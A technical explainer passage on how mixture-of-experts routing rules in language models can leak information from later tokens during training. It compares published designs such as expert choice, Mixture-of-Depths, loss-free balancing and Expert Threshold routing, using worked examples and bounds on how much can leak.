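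Some of the disappointment may not have come from training. *Llama 4*, an Interconnects newsletter post from the days after the release, reports that Meta promoted Maverick with a high score on the chatbot ranking site LMArena, but the model that earned the score was different from the one people could download. Users who expected the first model and got the second would have been disappointed whatever routing rule Meta had used.

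### Gemini 2 Pro

The evidence about Gemini is even weaker. After explaining that token dropping can break causality, Dwarkesh Patel writes, "Apparently this was an issue with Gemini 2 Pro." His later study cards, *Pretraining parallelisms and failed runs*, list this among "rumored" causes of training problems. Google does not seem to have commented.

His post describes a real mechanism, score-based dropping, in which experts ignore the tokens that rank lowest for them. Google's public training software, MaxText, also supports dropping. Its *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Configuration* describes modes with and without dropping, and gives 1.0 to 1.25 as common capacity factors for the dropping modes. However, MaxText's support for dropping doesn't show whether Google's commercial models use it.

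The word "issue" could also mean either that Google found a leak during development and removed it, or that the released model had one. Dropping tokens can also do harm without any leak, especially if Google dropped them in training but not in use. The rumour is a reason to check for leaks in models that drop tokens, but it doesn't show how much damage a leak causes.

### Why would so small a deviation matter?

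In his post, Dwarkesh Patel asks why breaking causality is so harmful when the deviation is minor. The answer in his study cards is that the model learns "the trivial solution of copying the answer" and the gradient carries no useful signal.

This is only partly true for routing. It would be fully true if attention had no causal mask, because the model could then see the next token directly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the raw score of the correct token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. For example, if a model has not yet learned that "vineyard" makes "wine" likely, it might give "wine" a probability of 50% after "At the vineyard we drank some", and the gradient would have size 0.5. If a routing cue raises the probability to 99%, the gradient shrinks to 0.01, so the training signal for learning the connection with "vineyard" is fifty times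 weaker. During generation, the cue is absent and the model has not learned the connection.

But this affects only positions with a reliable cue. Even with Wang and colleagues' 512-token pools, the loss fell by only about 10%, so the model still had to predict most of the text without leaked information.

Another answer draws on a remark elsewhere in the post that "variance can average out, but bias compounds". Random errors in the gradient push the weights in different directions from batch to batch and largely cancel, while a cue with a consistent meaning pushes them the same way every time. Over trillions of tokens, a model could come to depend on a cue whose effect would be too small to distinguish from noise in a short experiment.

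The most practical objection to a small leak is that developers choose between designs by their loss. Lin and colleagues' results show how choosing this way can go wrong. Their MoE design reached a given pretraining loss with 3.7 times less computation than a dense model. When they also let tokens skip whole layers, the figure rose to 4.2 times, but the combined model did worse in causal generation. They attribute this to its sensitivity to routing errors, and leakage may have played no part. A developer who looked only at pretraining loss would still have chosen the model that was worse at generation.

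Patel and colleagues tell a similar but unsourced story about GPT-4.5. OpenAI was measuring progress on internal code that it believed was absent from the training data, and the model seemed to be generalising well. Partway through the run, the team realised that some of this code had been copied from public sources and that the model had memorised it. The story describes the same kind of danger, in which a small flaw in a measurement can affect every decision based on it.

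However, the deviation may be too small to notice. Sun and colleagues proved that the leak per token shrinks as the pool grows, and found almost no gap between training and causal routing in pools of 8,000 tokens or more. Their theorem limits the leak to about 0.002 bits per token for each MoE layer, given Behemoth's 16 experts, 16-bit cutoffs and the 128,000-token pool in the SemiAnalysis example. If Meta used pools of that size, leakage probably doesn't explain a failure on Behemoth's scale, and the change of router is a better explanation.

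A batch of millions of tokens can still consist of many separate pools, each holding only a few sequences. In NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts package*, for example, the software calculates each expert's capacity from the tokens on one processor and drops the surplus before the processors exchange tokens. With 8,000 tokens in each pool, the limit on the leak for Behemoth would be sixteen times higher, at 0.03 bits per token for each layer, or 1.5 bits per token over 50 such layers. A leak that large would matter a great deal if a model learned to use all of it, but the models in the experiments seem to have used only a small part of what their routing allowed.

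## Routing that looks ahead in training but not in generation

A developer who has trained a model with non-causal routing can replace the routing rule before generating text. Meta's researchers did this for MoMa by training a second set of routers. The replacement makes generation possible, but the model may already have learned to use a leak during training. How much performance the model then loses depends on how closely the new rule imitates the old one and how much the rest of the network relies on information that only the old rule supplied.

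### Balanced assignment in training

Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, give every expert exactly the same number of tokens during training. For a pool of T tokens and E experts, they choose an expert aₜ for each token t so as to

maximise Σₜ hₜ · w(aₜ), with T/E tokens for each expert.

Here hₜ is the token's vector and w(a) is a learned vector for expert a. Their dot product is the router's score. S-BASE, which became unstable in Clark and colleagues' experiments, is a later variant.

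As in S-BASE, the solution corrects each expert's scores for its popularity in the pool, so later tokens can move an earlier one away from its best expert. At test time, Lewis and colleagues drop the balancing because it "leaks information about tokens in the future context", and send each token to its highest-scoring expert. That may not be the expert that similar tokens went to in training.

The change of rule does not affect the leak in training, but shuffling tokens across processors weakens it. Lewis and colleagues shuffled tokens to help experts specialise in particular subjects, and Clark and colleagues later shuffled them too. The main experiments by Lewis and colleagues used 128 processors with two 1,024-token sequences each. After the shuffle, each pool of 2,048 tokens holds only about eight from any one sequence, so the corrections mostly reflect other texts.

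Dropping the corrections may also change few routes. Lewis and colleagues report that the trained router spreads tokens fairly evenly without any constraint. If the spread were perfectly even, sending each token to its best expert would already solve the assignment problem, and dropping the corrections would change no routes. With the same hardware and training time, BASE had better validation perplexity than their version of Switch, and about the same as token choice with two experts per token. That comparison doesn't isolate how much changing the rule raises perplexity. But if they measured perplexity with the test-time rule, any increase was too small to put BASE behind.

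### Choosing which tokens skip a block

In Mixture-of-Depths, Raposo and colleagues apply expert choice to whole transformer blocks, including attention. A routed block has room for C of the S tokens in a sequence and computes

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + rᵢ · fᵢ(X) if rᵢ > P, and xᵢ′ = xᵢ otherwise.

Here rᵢ is the router's score for token i, P is a cutoff that exactly C tokens exceed, X is the set of those tokens, and f is attention followed by a feed-forward network. The best results came from routing every other block with C = 256 and S = 2,048, so each routed block processes 12.5% of the tokens and the rest skip it. For the same training computation, Mixture-of-Depths improved the training objective by up to 1.5% over an ordinary transformer.

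Skipped tokens also drop out of the block's attention, which makes leaked information available sooner than in an MoE layer. A selected token attends only to earlier selected tokens, so if a token after it takes the place of one before it, the change can affect its output within the same block.

Raposo and colleagues tested two repairs. One is an auxiliary loss on the router,

−zᵢ log σ(rᵢ) − (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − σ(rᵢ)),

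where zᵢ is 1 if the block selects token i and 0 otherwise, and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss pushes σ(rᵢ) above 0.5 for selected tokens and below 0.5 for the rest. In generation, a token goes through the block if σ(rᵢ) exceeds 0.5. This changed the main objective by about 0.2–0.3%, which is up to a fifth of the largest gain from the method.

The other fix is a small separate network that receives the same input as the router and predicts whether the block will select the token. Its gradient doesn't reach the rest of the model, so training it doesn't affect the main objective.

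Training still uses the look-ahead selection in both cases, so neither repair completely removes the leak, but they should affect it differently. The separate predictor does not change the router's scores. The auxiliary loss pulls the cutoff in every sequence towards the same value, and a cutoff that barely varies carries little information about later tokens. Part of the performance drop from the auxiliary loss may therefore come from losing some leaked information, though Raposo and colleagues did not test this.

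They evaluated their models causally, with the predictor in place of the top-k selection, on 256,000 held-out sequences (about 500 million tokens). They plot the results and describe the degradation as "minimal" but don't give a number. Some of the models still outperformed the best ordinary transformer for the same training budget, so in those models the gap was smaller than the original advantage of at most 1.5%. Sun and colleagues found a gap of 1.3% of the loss with single-sequence pools, which would have erased most of that advantage.

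The theorem about stored cutoffs also limits the leak to 192 bits per sequence, or 0.09 bits per token, for a model with 12 routed blocks and 16-bit cutoffs, ignoring ties. That is about 3% of the 3.25-bit loss of Wang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model. This limit is larger than the 1.5% advantage of Mixture-of-Depths, so the theorem alone can't show that the advantage is real. The causal evaluation is better evidence for it. A control with random routing did far worse than learned routing, but random routing removes the useful choice of tokens along with any leak.

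### What 99% accuracy shows

Raposo and colleagues report that the selection is easy to predict, with accuracy quickly reaching 99%. This accuracy does not by itself show that the selection hardly depends on later tokens, because 87.5% of tokens skip a routed block and a predictor that always answered "skip" would be right that often.

Fano's inequality converts an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. For a yes-or-no decision Z, and a predictor that receives input Y and is wrong with probability e,

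H(Z | Y) ≤ −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

H(Z | Y) is the average number of bits needed to convey Z to someone who knows Y. With e = 0.01, the limit is 0.08 bits per decision. A model with 24 blocks that routes every other one makes 12 such decisions per token, so the limit is about 1 bit per token. At 97% accuracy, which the predictor passed early in training, the limit is 2.3 bits per token.

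An accuracy of 99% is compatible with a leak equal to nearly a third of the loss. The limit from the stored cutoffs is about ten times stricter, so the accuracy figure does not tighten the limit the theorem already gives. Fano's inequality gives a looser limit because it treats each decision separately, whereas all 2,048 decisions in a block depend on the same cutoff. By the middle of a sequence, the decisions so far have narrowed down where the cutoff can lie, and later decisions add little information.

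The predictor's input can also carry information about later tokens. The predictor reads the vector that enters the router, and in every routed block except the first, look-ahead selections in earlier blocks have already affected that vector. If a sequence has many high-scoring tokens near its end, the first routed block will skip more of the early ones. A later block's predictor can use those skips as evidence that its own cutoff will probably be high too. In generation, the predictor has only information from past tokens, so its accuracy could be lower than 99%.

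An error rate of 1% means about 20 wrong decisions per block in a 2,048-token sequence. If half of these errors send selected tokens around the block, the predictor misses about 4% of the 256 selected tokens. If errors in different blocks were independent, 11% of tokens would meet at least one wrong decision over 12 blocks. Sun and colleagues object to such repairs because the predictions can be noisy and unstable. However, most errors should involve tokens that score close to the cutoff, where the router's scores only weakly favor one decision over the other.

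### Accurate prediction with poor results

A later design provides a better test of how much prediction accuracy matters. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) saves parameters by passing tokens through the same block of layers up to three times. In the expert-choice version, every token takes the first pass, the top two thirds take the second, and the top third take the last. A token that has stopped cannot re-enter. Bae and colleagues tried both of Raposo and colleagues' repairs with various router designs and measured how well each predicted the selection.

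| Repair | Prediction accuracy | Positions never selected for the last pass | Loss on web text (nats) | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | – | 0% | 2.934 | 39.1% |
| Auxiliary loss, final design | 99.2% | 0.1% | 2.867 | 40.1% |
| Auxiliary loss, another design | 100.0% | 65.9% | 2.919 | 35.5% |
| Separate predictor, tanh router | 98.6% | 66.7% | 2.872 | 36.2% |
| Separate predictor, sigmoid router | 50.0% | 66.7% | 2.887 | 39.8% |

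Few-shot accuracy is the average over a set of benchmarks, most of which include a few worked examples in the prompt. Two designs with nearly perfect prediction scored lower than random selection, while a design whose predictor was right only half the time scored close to the best design.

The middle column helps explain this. The last pass has room for a third of the tokens, so if two thirds of positions are never selected, the router is choosing the same positions in every text. That choice is easy to predict and contains no information about later words, but it also ignores the text's content. The tanh router still reached almost the lowest loss in the table. A rule tied to particular positions may have worked on the web text, which came in sequences of a fixed length, but failed on benchmark prompts, which vary in length. If so, these models had a training-generation gap unrelated to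 leakage.

The result for the last design is harder to interpret. Either the benchmarks used the look-ahead selection, so the predictor's mistakes did not affect the scores, or the model performed well despite wrong routes.

Bae and colleagues prefer the auxiliary loss. In one model trained with it, the scores of selected tokens cluster near 1 and the rest near 0. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 therefore selects almost the same tokens as the look-ahead rule, so the actual cutoff conveys very little about later tokens. In this model, the auxiliary loss seems to have removed most of the leak from training as well as making generation possible.

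### Does the leak explain the advantage of expert choice?

In the token-choice version of Mixture-of-Recursions, the router uses each token's own vector to set how many passes that token takes, so nothing leaks. This version performed clearly worse than the expert-choice version with the same training computation.

| Model | Parameters (without embeddings) | Validation loss (nats) | Few-shot accuracy |
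|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 315 million | 2.782 | 42.3% |
| Three passes, expert choice | 118 million | 2.793 | 42.6% |
| Three passes, token choice | 118 million | 2.916 | 40.0% |

A leak could produce such a difference if the validation loss was computed with the look-ahead selection, but 0.124 nats (0.18 bits) per token looks too large to come from a leak. Every token takes the first pass, so only the other two passes have a cutoff. Two 32-bit cutoffs in a sequence of about 2,000 tokens can convey at most 0.03 bits per token, or 0.04 with ties, which is less than a quarter of the difference.

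Controls with random routers also suggest that expert choice's lower loss need not come from leakage. In shorter runs on 10 billion tokens, Bae and colleagues replaced both learned routers with random ones, whose choices did not depend on the text and so could not leak anything. Expert choice still had the lower loss (2.934, against 3.027 for token choice), and the gap was larger than the one between the learned routers in the same series of experiments (2.867 and 2.936). Other differences between the two versions could account for the gap. With expert choice, for example, each pass adds its output to the token's current vector, while with token choice only the last pass has a residual connection.

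### Converting a model that already exists

Raposo et al. and Bae et al. trained their models from scratch. In *MoDification*, Zhang, Zhong et al. (2024) took already trained models and trained them for about 10 billion more tokens with Mixture-of-Depths routing, selecting 512 of every 4,096 tokens. They compared this with a fixed threshold, which lets any number of tokens through.

| Model | Test | Original | Top-k selection | Fixed threshold |
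|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | MMLU (multiple choice) | 45.0 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | GSM8K (written maths solutions) | 12.1 | 0.0 | 10.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | MMLU | 68.6 | 41.2 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | GSM8K | 53.4 | 0.0 | 38.0 |

The top-k models could not solve a single maths problem, but this was not visible in the training loss, which fell smoothly in both cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed number of tokens, which forces important layers to skip as many tokens as unimportant ones.

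The switch from look-ahead to causal routing may have contributed to the damage. The 70-billion-parameter model still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, where the whole question is available before the model answers, but it scored zero when it had to write out a solution token by token. But the smaller model fell to the level of guessing even on MMLU, so much of the damage had some other cause. A model that has always processed every token in every layer may need more than 10 billion tokens of training to adapt to skipping.

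### A budget for the whole sequence

The sequence-level rule of Wen and colleagues needs no predictor. With T tokens, E experts and an average of K experts per token, it compares all T · E scores in a sequence and keeps the highest T · K. A token can therefore get more or fewer than K experts, with a minimum of one and a maximum of K + 2.

To generate text, the program stores the scores of all tokens so far in what Wen and colleagues call an Expert Cache. At token m, it finds the highest m · K of the m · E scores and runs the experts whose scores for token m are among them. It cannot revise the routes of earlier tokens. The cache is small, and generation was about 1% slower than with ordinary token choice.

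An invented example with four experts and K = 2 shows how the rules differ. Token 1's scores are 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, and either of two tokens might follow it.

| Scores of token 2 | Experts for token 1 in training | Experts for token 1 in generation | Experts for token 2 under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32, 0.30, 0.29, 0.09 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In training, the next token can be identified from the number of experts assigned to token 1. In generation, token 1 always gets two experts, which never happens in training in this example. The cache thus makes generation possible but does not remove the leak from training.

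The first row also contradicts Wen and colleagues' guarantee that the total number of experts used after m tokens never exceeds m · K. Here two tokens use five experts, but the budget is four. The guarantee would hold only if the program could take an expert back from token 1. If the scores of all tokens followed the same distribution, the total would match the budget on average, but individual texts could exceed it.

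All the experts in a layer share one cutoff, so little information can leak per token in long texts. In a 12-layer model that Wen and colleagues trained from scratch on sequences of about 1,000 tokens, 16-bit cutoffs could leak at most 0.19 bits per token. The limit is higher for short texts. OLMoE has 16 layers, so a 200-token maths solution could leak up to 1.3 bits per token during fine-tuning.

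Results on generated answers suggest that any leak did little harm. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE for at most 200 steps and compared the two rules on five tasks in mathematics, programming, summarisation and law. With eight experts per token, the sequence-level rule averaged 31.5 and token choice 29.7. With two experts, the scores were 22.0 and 14.5. Applying the cached rule to a model fine-tuned with token choice gave an average of 29.3, so the rule only helped a model that had been trained with it. The gain from look-ahead training therefore remained under causal routing, although 200 steps may be too few for a model to learn to use leaked information.

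The models trained from scratch had more time to learn it, over about 30 billion tokens. They scored 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than token-choice models on benchmarks such as LAMBADA and ARC. But such benchmarks usually score supplied answers rather than generated ones, so a developer could run them with either rule. Only results with the cached rule would be evidence about generation.

Another measurement suggests that the two rules differ most on early tokens. As OLMoE wrote out maths solutions, the average number of experts per token rose steadily. Wen and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to save the budget for later steps. The rise also implies that later tokens tend to have more high scores. In training, those scores raise the cutoff for the whole text and leave fewer experts for the early tokens. In generation, the later tokens don't exist yet, so early tokens get more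 experts than they did in training.

Other models may have the opposite mismatch. When Sun and colleagues trained with expert choice over single sequences, the first token went through about ten experts on average, while the average over all tokens was one. The cached rule always gives the first token exactly K experts, so with K = 1 that token would go through one expert in generation instead of about ten.

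## Routing rules that never look ahead

A routing rule can be used unchanged during generation if it depends only on the current token, earlier tokens, and values fixed before the model reads the text. Several published rules meet this condition and differ mainly in how evenly they distribute tokens among the experts. Two other proposals still let some later tokens affect earlier ones, although their developers present them as safe.

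### A loss that penalises imbalance

Token choice without a capacity limit is causal, but nothing in it keeps the load even. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss. For a sequence of T tokens, Wang and colleagues write it as

L = α · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

fᵢ = (E / KT) · (number of tokens that select expert i)

Pᵢ = (1/T) · Σₜ sᵢ(t)

The load fᵢ equals 1 when expert i gets an equal share of tokens, Pᵢ is the expert's average score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Because fᵢ has no gradient, training can reduce the penalty only through the scores. Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and each token uses one. If three of four tokens go to A, then f is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so the penalty pushes every score for A down three times as hard as every score for B.

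The penalty's counts include later tokens, but this does not cause a leak, because the program computes the penalty after it has routed every token and made every prediction. The penalty can change only the weights, and the new weights first apply to the next batch. For fixed weights, the route of token t depends only on that token's own scores. If the same text appears again in training, the weights will reflect its later tokens, as they do with everything a model learns from its training data. This gives no advantage on held-out text, whereas a routing leak does.

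Penalising unbalanced load can conflict with training the model to predict well. When Wang and colleagues varied the penalty's weight α from 0 to 0.01, small values left the load badly unbalanced and large ones noticeably worsened the model's predictions. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) also cautions that a stronger penalty can hurt the main task when the penalty's gradients work against specialisation.

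### A bias from earlier batches

Wang and colleagues' own method, loss-free balancing, replaces the penalty with a bias bᵢ for each expert. The layer picks the K experts with the highest sᵢ(t) + bᵢ but still multiplies their outputs by the unbiased scores. After each batch, the program counts the tokens cᵢ that each expert received and updates the bias:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(c̄ − cᵢ)

Here c̄ is the average count and u is a small step, set to 0.001 in the main experiments. The update works as follows for a hypothetical batch of 1,200 tokens with three experts and K = 1.

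| Expert | Tokens received | Average minus received | Old bias | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | −200 | 0 | −0.001 |
| B | 350 | +50 | 0 | +0.001 |
| C | 250 | +150 | 0 | +0.001 |

A token that scores 0.501 for A and 0.500 for B goes to A in this batch. In the next batch, a token with the same scores has biased scores of 0.500 and 0.501, so it goes to B, and the layer multiplies B's output by the original score of 0.500. The bias update uses only the sign of the error, so C's bias rises by the same amount as B's even though C is further below the average.

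Wang and colleagues compute the biases only from earlier batches, because applying new biases to the batch that produced them would make an early token's route depend on which experts later tokens chose, as in S-BASE. The biases stay constant while a batch is running, like the weights, and can keep their final values during generation.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on a validation set. The last column shows how far the busiest expert's load exceeded the mean load, averaged across layers.

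| Parameters | Method | Perplexity | Excess load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Penalty | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion | Penalty | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

The bias balances the load much better than the penalty does, but its improvement in perplexity may not be real. That improvement is about 0.006 nats per token at both sizes, and Clark and colleagues found differences of up to 0.01 between runs with different random seeds. When Wang and colleagues used softmax scores instead of sigmoid ones, perplexity was almost the same with the bias (9.599) as with the penalty (9.604). Sun and colleagues also found little difference in their 575-million-parameter model, where token choice had a validation loss of 2.893 with no balancing, 2.892 with the penalty and 2.898 with the bias. The best reason to use the bias is therefore that it balances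 the load without making predictions noticeably worse.

*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that the load of each of E experts eventually comes within E − 1 tokens of its target and stays there. With 64 experts, the bound is 63 tokens. Wang and colleagues measured a much larger excess in their 1-billion-parameter model: 4% of a target of about 221,000 tokens per batch, or roughly 8,800 tokens. This is unsurprising because the texts and the router's weights change from batch to batch.

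### Better biases

Quantile balancing, a newer method from 苏剑林's *MoE World Tour*, calculates the bias directly instead of adjusting it in small steps. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it in terms of the bias each expert would need to win each token. For every token in a batch, the program finds the biased score an expert has to beat to be among the K chosen, then subtracts the expert's unbiased score to get the bias it needs. The paper's models use 6 of 256 experts per token, so each expert's fair share is 2.3% of tokens. The program sorts each expert's needed biases and picks the value that would win the expert that share. It uses this value for the next batch, so the method is causal for the same reason as loss-free balancing.

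Computing the quantile exactly across all processors, instead of averaging a separate quantile from each, improved balance and predictions in a 7.5-billion-parameter model. But no fixed bias can balance every small group of texts. After training on 500 billion tokens, the busiest expert in the least balanced layer received 44% more tokens than average over a whole batch, and about six times the average in the smaller batches that the processors handle at once. Such uneven loads slow training, and expert choice avoids them by construction.

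Neitemeier and colleagues added a correction to the gradients of the router's scores, based on each expert's load in the local batch. This reduced the busiest expert's load in these smaller batches from about six times the average to about five. Like the penalty, the correction affects only later weights, not the current routes. It made the balance over the whole batch slightly worse, with an excess of 63% instead of 44%, while average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 48.25% to 48.56%. They trained each version only once, so the gain could be noise.

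A bias can also adapt to a single text without leaking, if it uses only the tokens so far. Chang (2026), in *Causal Routing Bias for Aux-Loss-Free MoE Training*, gives each expert a penalty βᵢ that starts at zero in every sequence. Token t goes to the K experts with the highest sᵢ(t) − βᵢ, and the program then updates every penalty:

βᵢ ← βᵢ + η · (xᵢ − K/E)

Here xᵢ is 1 if token t used expert i and 0 otherwise. With four experts, K = 1 and η = 0.01, an expert's penalty rises by 0.0075 when it receives a token, while the other three fall by 0.0025. If the next token scores 0.505 for that expert and 0.500 for another, it would then go to the other. The penalties at position t depend only on the routes of earlier tokens, so this rule can respond to the current text immediately and still be causal.

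The drawback is that the program has to route the tokens of a sequence one after another, even in training. Chang estimates that this lengthens a training step by only about 1%, because routing is a small part of the work. In small runs, the load was far more even than with quantile balancing, but the loss curves were too close to show any effect on quality. The post is preliminary, and an AI coding tool wrote part of it.

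### A running average of each expert's cutoff

The biases above balance token choice. Expert Threshold routing, which Sun and colleagues published in March 2026, instead makes expert choice causal. Each expert keeps a threshold cᵢ, and token t goes through expert i if its score rᵢ(t) is higher than cᵢ. A token can therefore go through several routed experts or none. After routing a batch, the program finds the cutoff that expert choice would have used, which is the k-th highest score in the batch, and moves the threshold slightly towards it:

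cᵢ ← 0.999 · cᵢ + 0.001 · (k-th highest score in the batch)

For example, suppose an expert's threshold is 0.700 and the current batch's cutoff is 0.740. A token that scores 0.72 would miss the expert under expert choice but is routed to it here. The threshold then rises to 0.70004 for the next batch. Each decision depends only on the token's own score and a number from earlier batches, so later tokens cannot affect it. As with loss-free balancing, routing has to come before the update. Updating the threshold first would let the current batch influence its own routes, although only by moving the threshold a thousandth of the way toward the cutoff.

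At the start of training, scores change too fast for such a slow average to track. Most tokens then fall below an outdated threshold, and the experts receive too few of them. Sun and colleagues therefore use ordinary expert choice for the first 4,000 steps, about a fifth of training, while the average settles. The model can look ahead during this phase, so part of training is not causal even though the final routing rule is.

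The phase probably does little harm. Its pools are very large, about 262,000 tokens in the 2.4-billion-parameter model, so the theorem about stored cutoffs limits the leak to at most about 0.02 bits per token with 16-bit cutoffs, ignoring ties. The remaining four fifths of training would also penalise any reliance on a cue that had disappeared. When Sun and colleagues trained the smaller model without the warm-up, it reached the same loss, 2.844, so this phase does not explain the model's low loss. The model without the warm-up scored lower on the CORE benchmarks, 16.9 instead of 19.9, but these scores seem noisy, since another model without the warm-up scored 18.5 despite a higher loss.

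Capacity limits are another exception. To avoid running out of memory in training, Sun and colleagues require every expert to process between 50% and 150% of its target number of tokens. An expert above the upper limit drops tokens, and one below the lower limit takes extra tokens. Whether an expert processes a token can therefore depend on the rest of the batch, including later tokens. The limits rarely took effect after the warm-up, but they often did in the run without a warm-up, so that run also had look-ahead. Strictly causal training would require enough memory to do without these limits, or a way to apply them using only earlier tokens.

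Sun and colleagues compared the rules using causal routing for evaluation.

| Model | Dense | Token choice with penalty | Expert choice, large pool | Expert Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 575 million parameters | 3.002 | 2.892 | 2.843 | 2.844 |
| 2.4 billion parameters | 2.751 | 2.687 | 2.621 | 2.620 |

In the larger model, Expert Threshold had a loss 0.067 nats lower than token choice and needed 1.6 times fewer training tokens to reach the same loss. This gain cannot come from future information, because the model had none during evaluation. It more likely comes from the model's ability to use more computation on some tokens than on others. The advantage could be smaller in practice, because the token-choice models sent every token to exactly one of 16 routed experts. Many recent models use several smaller experts for each token, such as the 6 of 64 used by Wang and colleagues, and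 token choice might do better in that setting.

The drawback of routing without looking ahead is that each expert's load varies from batch to batch. An expert reaches its target share only on average, and a burst of similar tokens during generation can overload it.

### Routing by the previous segment

A rule can also choose experts for a whole stretch of text at once, provided it decides before reading that stretch. Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Lory*, divide sequences of 4,096 tokens into segments of 256. Instead of selecting a few experts, each layer averages the weights of all of them to make one merged expert:

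ē = softmax(R(average vector of the previous segment))

θ = Σᵢ ēᵢ · θᵢ

Here R is the router, θᵢ stands for the weights of expert i, and the merged expert θ processes every token in the current segment. Averaging the weights separately for every token would take too much compute to be practical. From the second segment on, the rule is causal because the merged expert depends only on a segment that has already ended.

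The first segment has no predecessor, so Zhong and colleagues use its own average vector. They stop the gradient at the router's output to prevent a leak, but the leak remains because the average still includes all 256 tokens. Changing token 200 therefore changes the merged expert that processes token 10. Stopping the gradient prevents training from making the later tokens' vectors more informative by this route, but the other layers can still learn to use the information already there. With 32 experts and 16-bit merging weights, each layer could leak at most 2 bits per token. That is not small, and unlike a yes-or-no selection, the merging weights vary smoothly with the text.

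The leak affects only a sixteenth of each sequence, however, so it is unlikely to explain Lory's main results. In a model with 0.3 billion active parameters, using 32 experts lowered perplexity on books to 15.5, compared with 18.0 for a dense model, which is a reduction in loss of 0.15 nats per token. To account for all of this, the loss on the first segment would have to fall by about 2.4 nats, when the dense model's average loss is only 2.9. Zhong and colleagues also report better results on tasks where the router uses only the prompt, which is available in full before the model answers.

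Routing by segment is coarse, and it works only if the previous segment is a good guide to the next. Training sequences often join unrelated documents, so Zhong and colleagues placed similar documents next to each other. In training, a version that chose the merged expert once, from the first segment, did much worse than one that updated the choice for each segment. During generation, however, Lory chooses once, from the prompt. Zhong and colleagues found no substantial difference on their tasks between this and updating the choice for each segment.

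### Routing by windows of earlier text

*Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with the first segment. Its router selects a whole transformer block, including attention, for each window of tokens, and it can use the same block several times or apply blocks in a different order for different texts. Routing every token separately made training unstable, because a query from one block then had to match keys from another.

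For every window after the first, the router uses the average vectors of all the earlier windows. For the first window, it uses the first token and a learned vector that is the same for every text. The first token is already available at every position in that window, so the routing choice reveals nothing about later tokens.

The windows shift from one routed layer to the next so that information can move between windows. This shift does not reintroduce a leak. With windows of four tokens and a shift of two, the first routed layer divides eight tokens into 1–4 and 5–8, and the second divides them into 1–2, 3–6 and 7–8. In the second layer, the block for tokens 3–6 depends on the vectors of tokens 1 and 2. Those vectors depend only on tokens 1 and 2, because the first layer chose their block from token 1 alone and its attention was causal. Token 3 is therefore unaffected by tokens 4 to 6.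 The same argument applies to every later layer.

Rahmani and colleagues report that a window-routed model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, performed about as well as a dense model with the same amount of computation. This shows that window routing can be causal without a large loss of quality, but not that it improves predictions at this size. The model also uses loss-free balancing, so its biases come from earlier batches. Its router gets a coarser training signal than a token-level router because all the tokens in a window share one decision.

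### Pools across different texts

Another approach keeps the competition between tokens but excludes later tokens of the same text. *Mixture of Tokens* groups only tokens at the same position in different sequences. For each expert, a softmax over the group gives every token a weight. The expert processes the weighted sum of the tokens, and each token receives the expert's output multiplied by its own weight.

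The grouping keeps out later tokens as long as each sequence in a group comes from a different document. If a program cuts a long document into two sequences of 1,024 tokens and puts both in one group, the fifth token of the first sequence mixes with token 1,029 of the document.

With 32 experts, Mixture of Tokens had a loss of 3.442, compared with 3.420 for an expert-choice model of the same size. When both models were trained entirely in 16-bit arithmetic, Mixture of Tokens had the lower loss, 3.661 compared with 3.728. In another experiment, the best version of Mixture of Tokens reached a dense model's final loss in a third of the training steps.

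In expert choice, each expert can pick the highest-scoring tokens from the same kind of pool, made up of the current tokens of different texts. Sun and colleagues attribute this approach to Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) and note that it preserves causality within each sequence. A pool that covers all positions of a batch breaks causality because it includes later tokens from the same text.

Both methods make a person's result depend on what other people are writing at the same time, and the attacks described earlier exploit this. The result can also change with the number of users, and a person who runs the model alone has no group. *Mixture of Tokens* proposes removing the dependence on other texts by using the trained weights to start a token-choice model, then training it for a further 10% of the original steps. In the experiment, 15,000 extra steps after the original 150,000 recovered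 the earlier loss.

### Sigmoid scores do not stop the leak

*Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) claims that leakage in expert choice comes from the softmax function, which makes tokens' scores depend on one another. The paper replaces softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score separately, and lets tokens compete only within their own sequence.

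The earlier example with "tea" and "wine", in which the expert has two places, shows what this changes.

| Token | Raw score | Sigmoid | Softmax, if "tea" | Softmax, if "wine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.302 | 0.250 |
| drank | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| some | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.273 | 0.226 |
| tea or wine | 0.2 or 0.9 | 0.550 or 0.711 | 0.202 | 0.338 |

A softmax over the tokens adds a second leak, through the weight on the expert's output. The expert takes "We" whether "tea" or "wine" comes later, but the weight is 0.302 with "tea" and 0.250 with "wine". The weight varies smoothly with the later tokens' scores, so training could even make those scores more informative. A sigmoid removes this leak because the weight is 0.646 in both cases.

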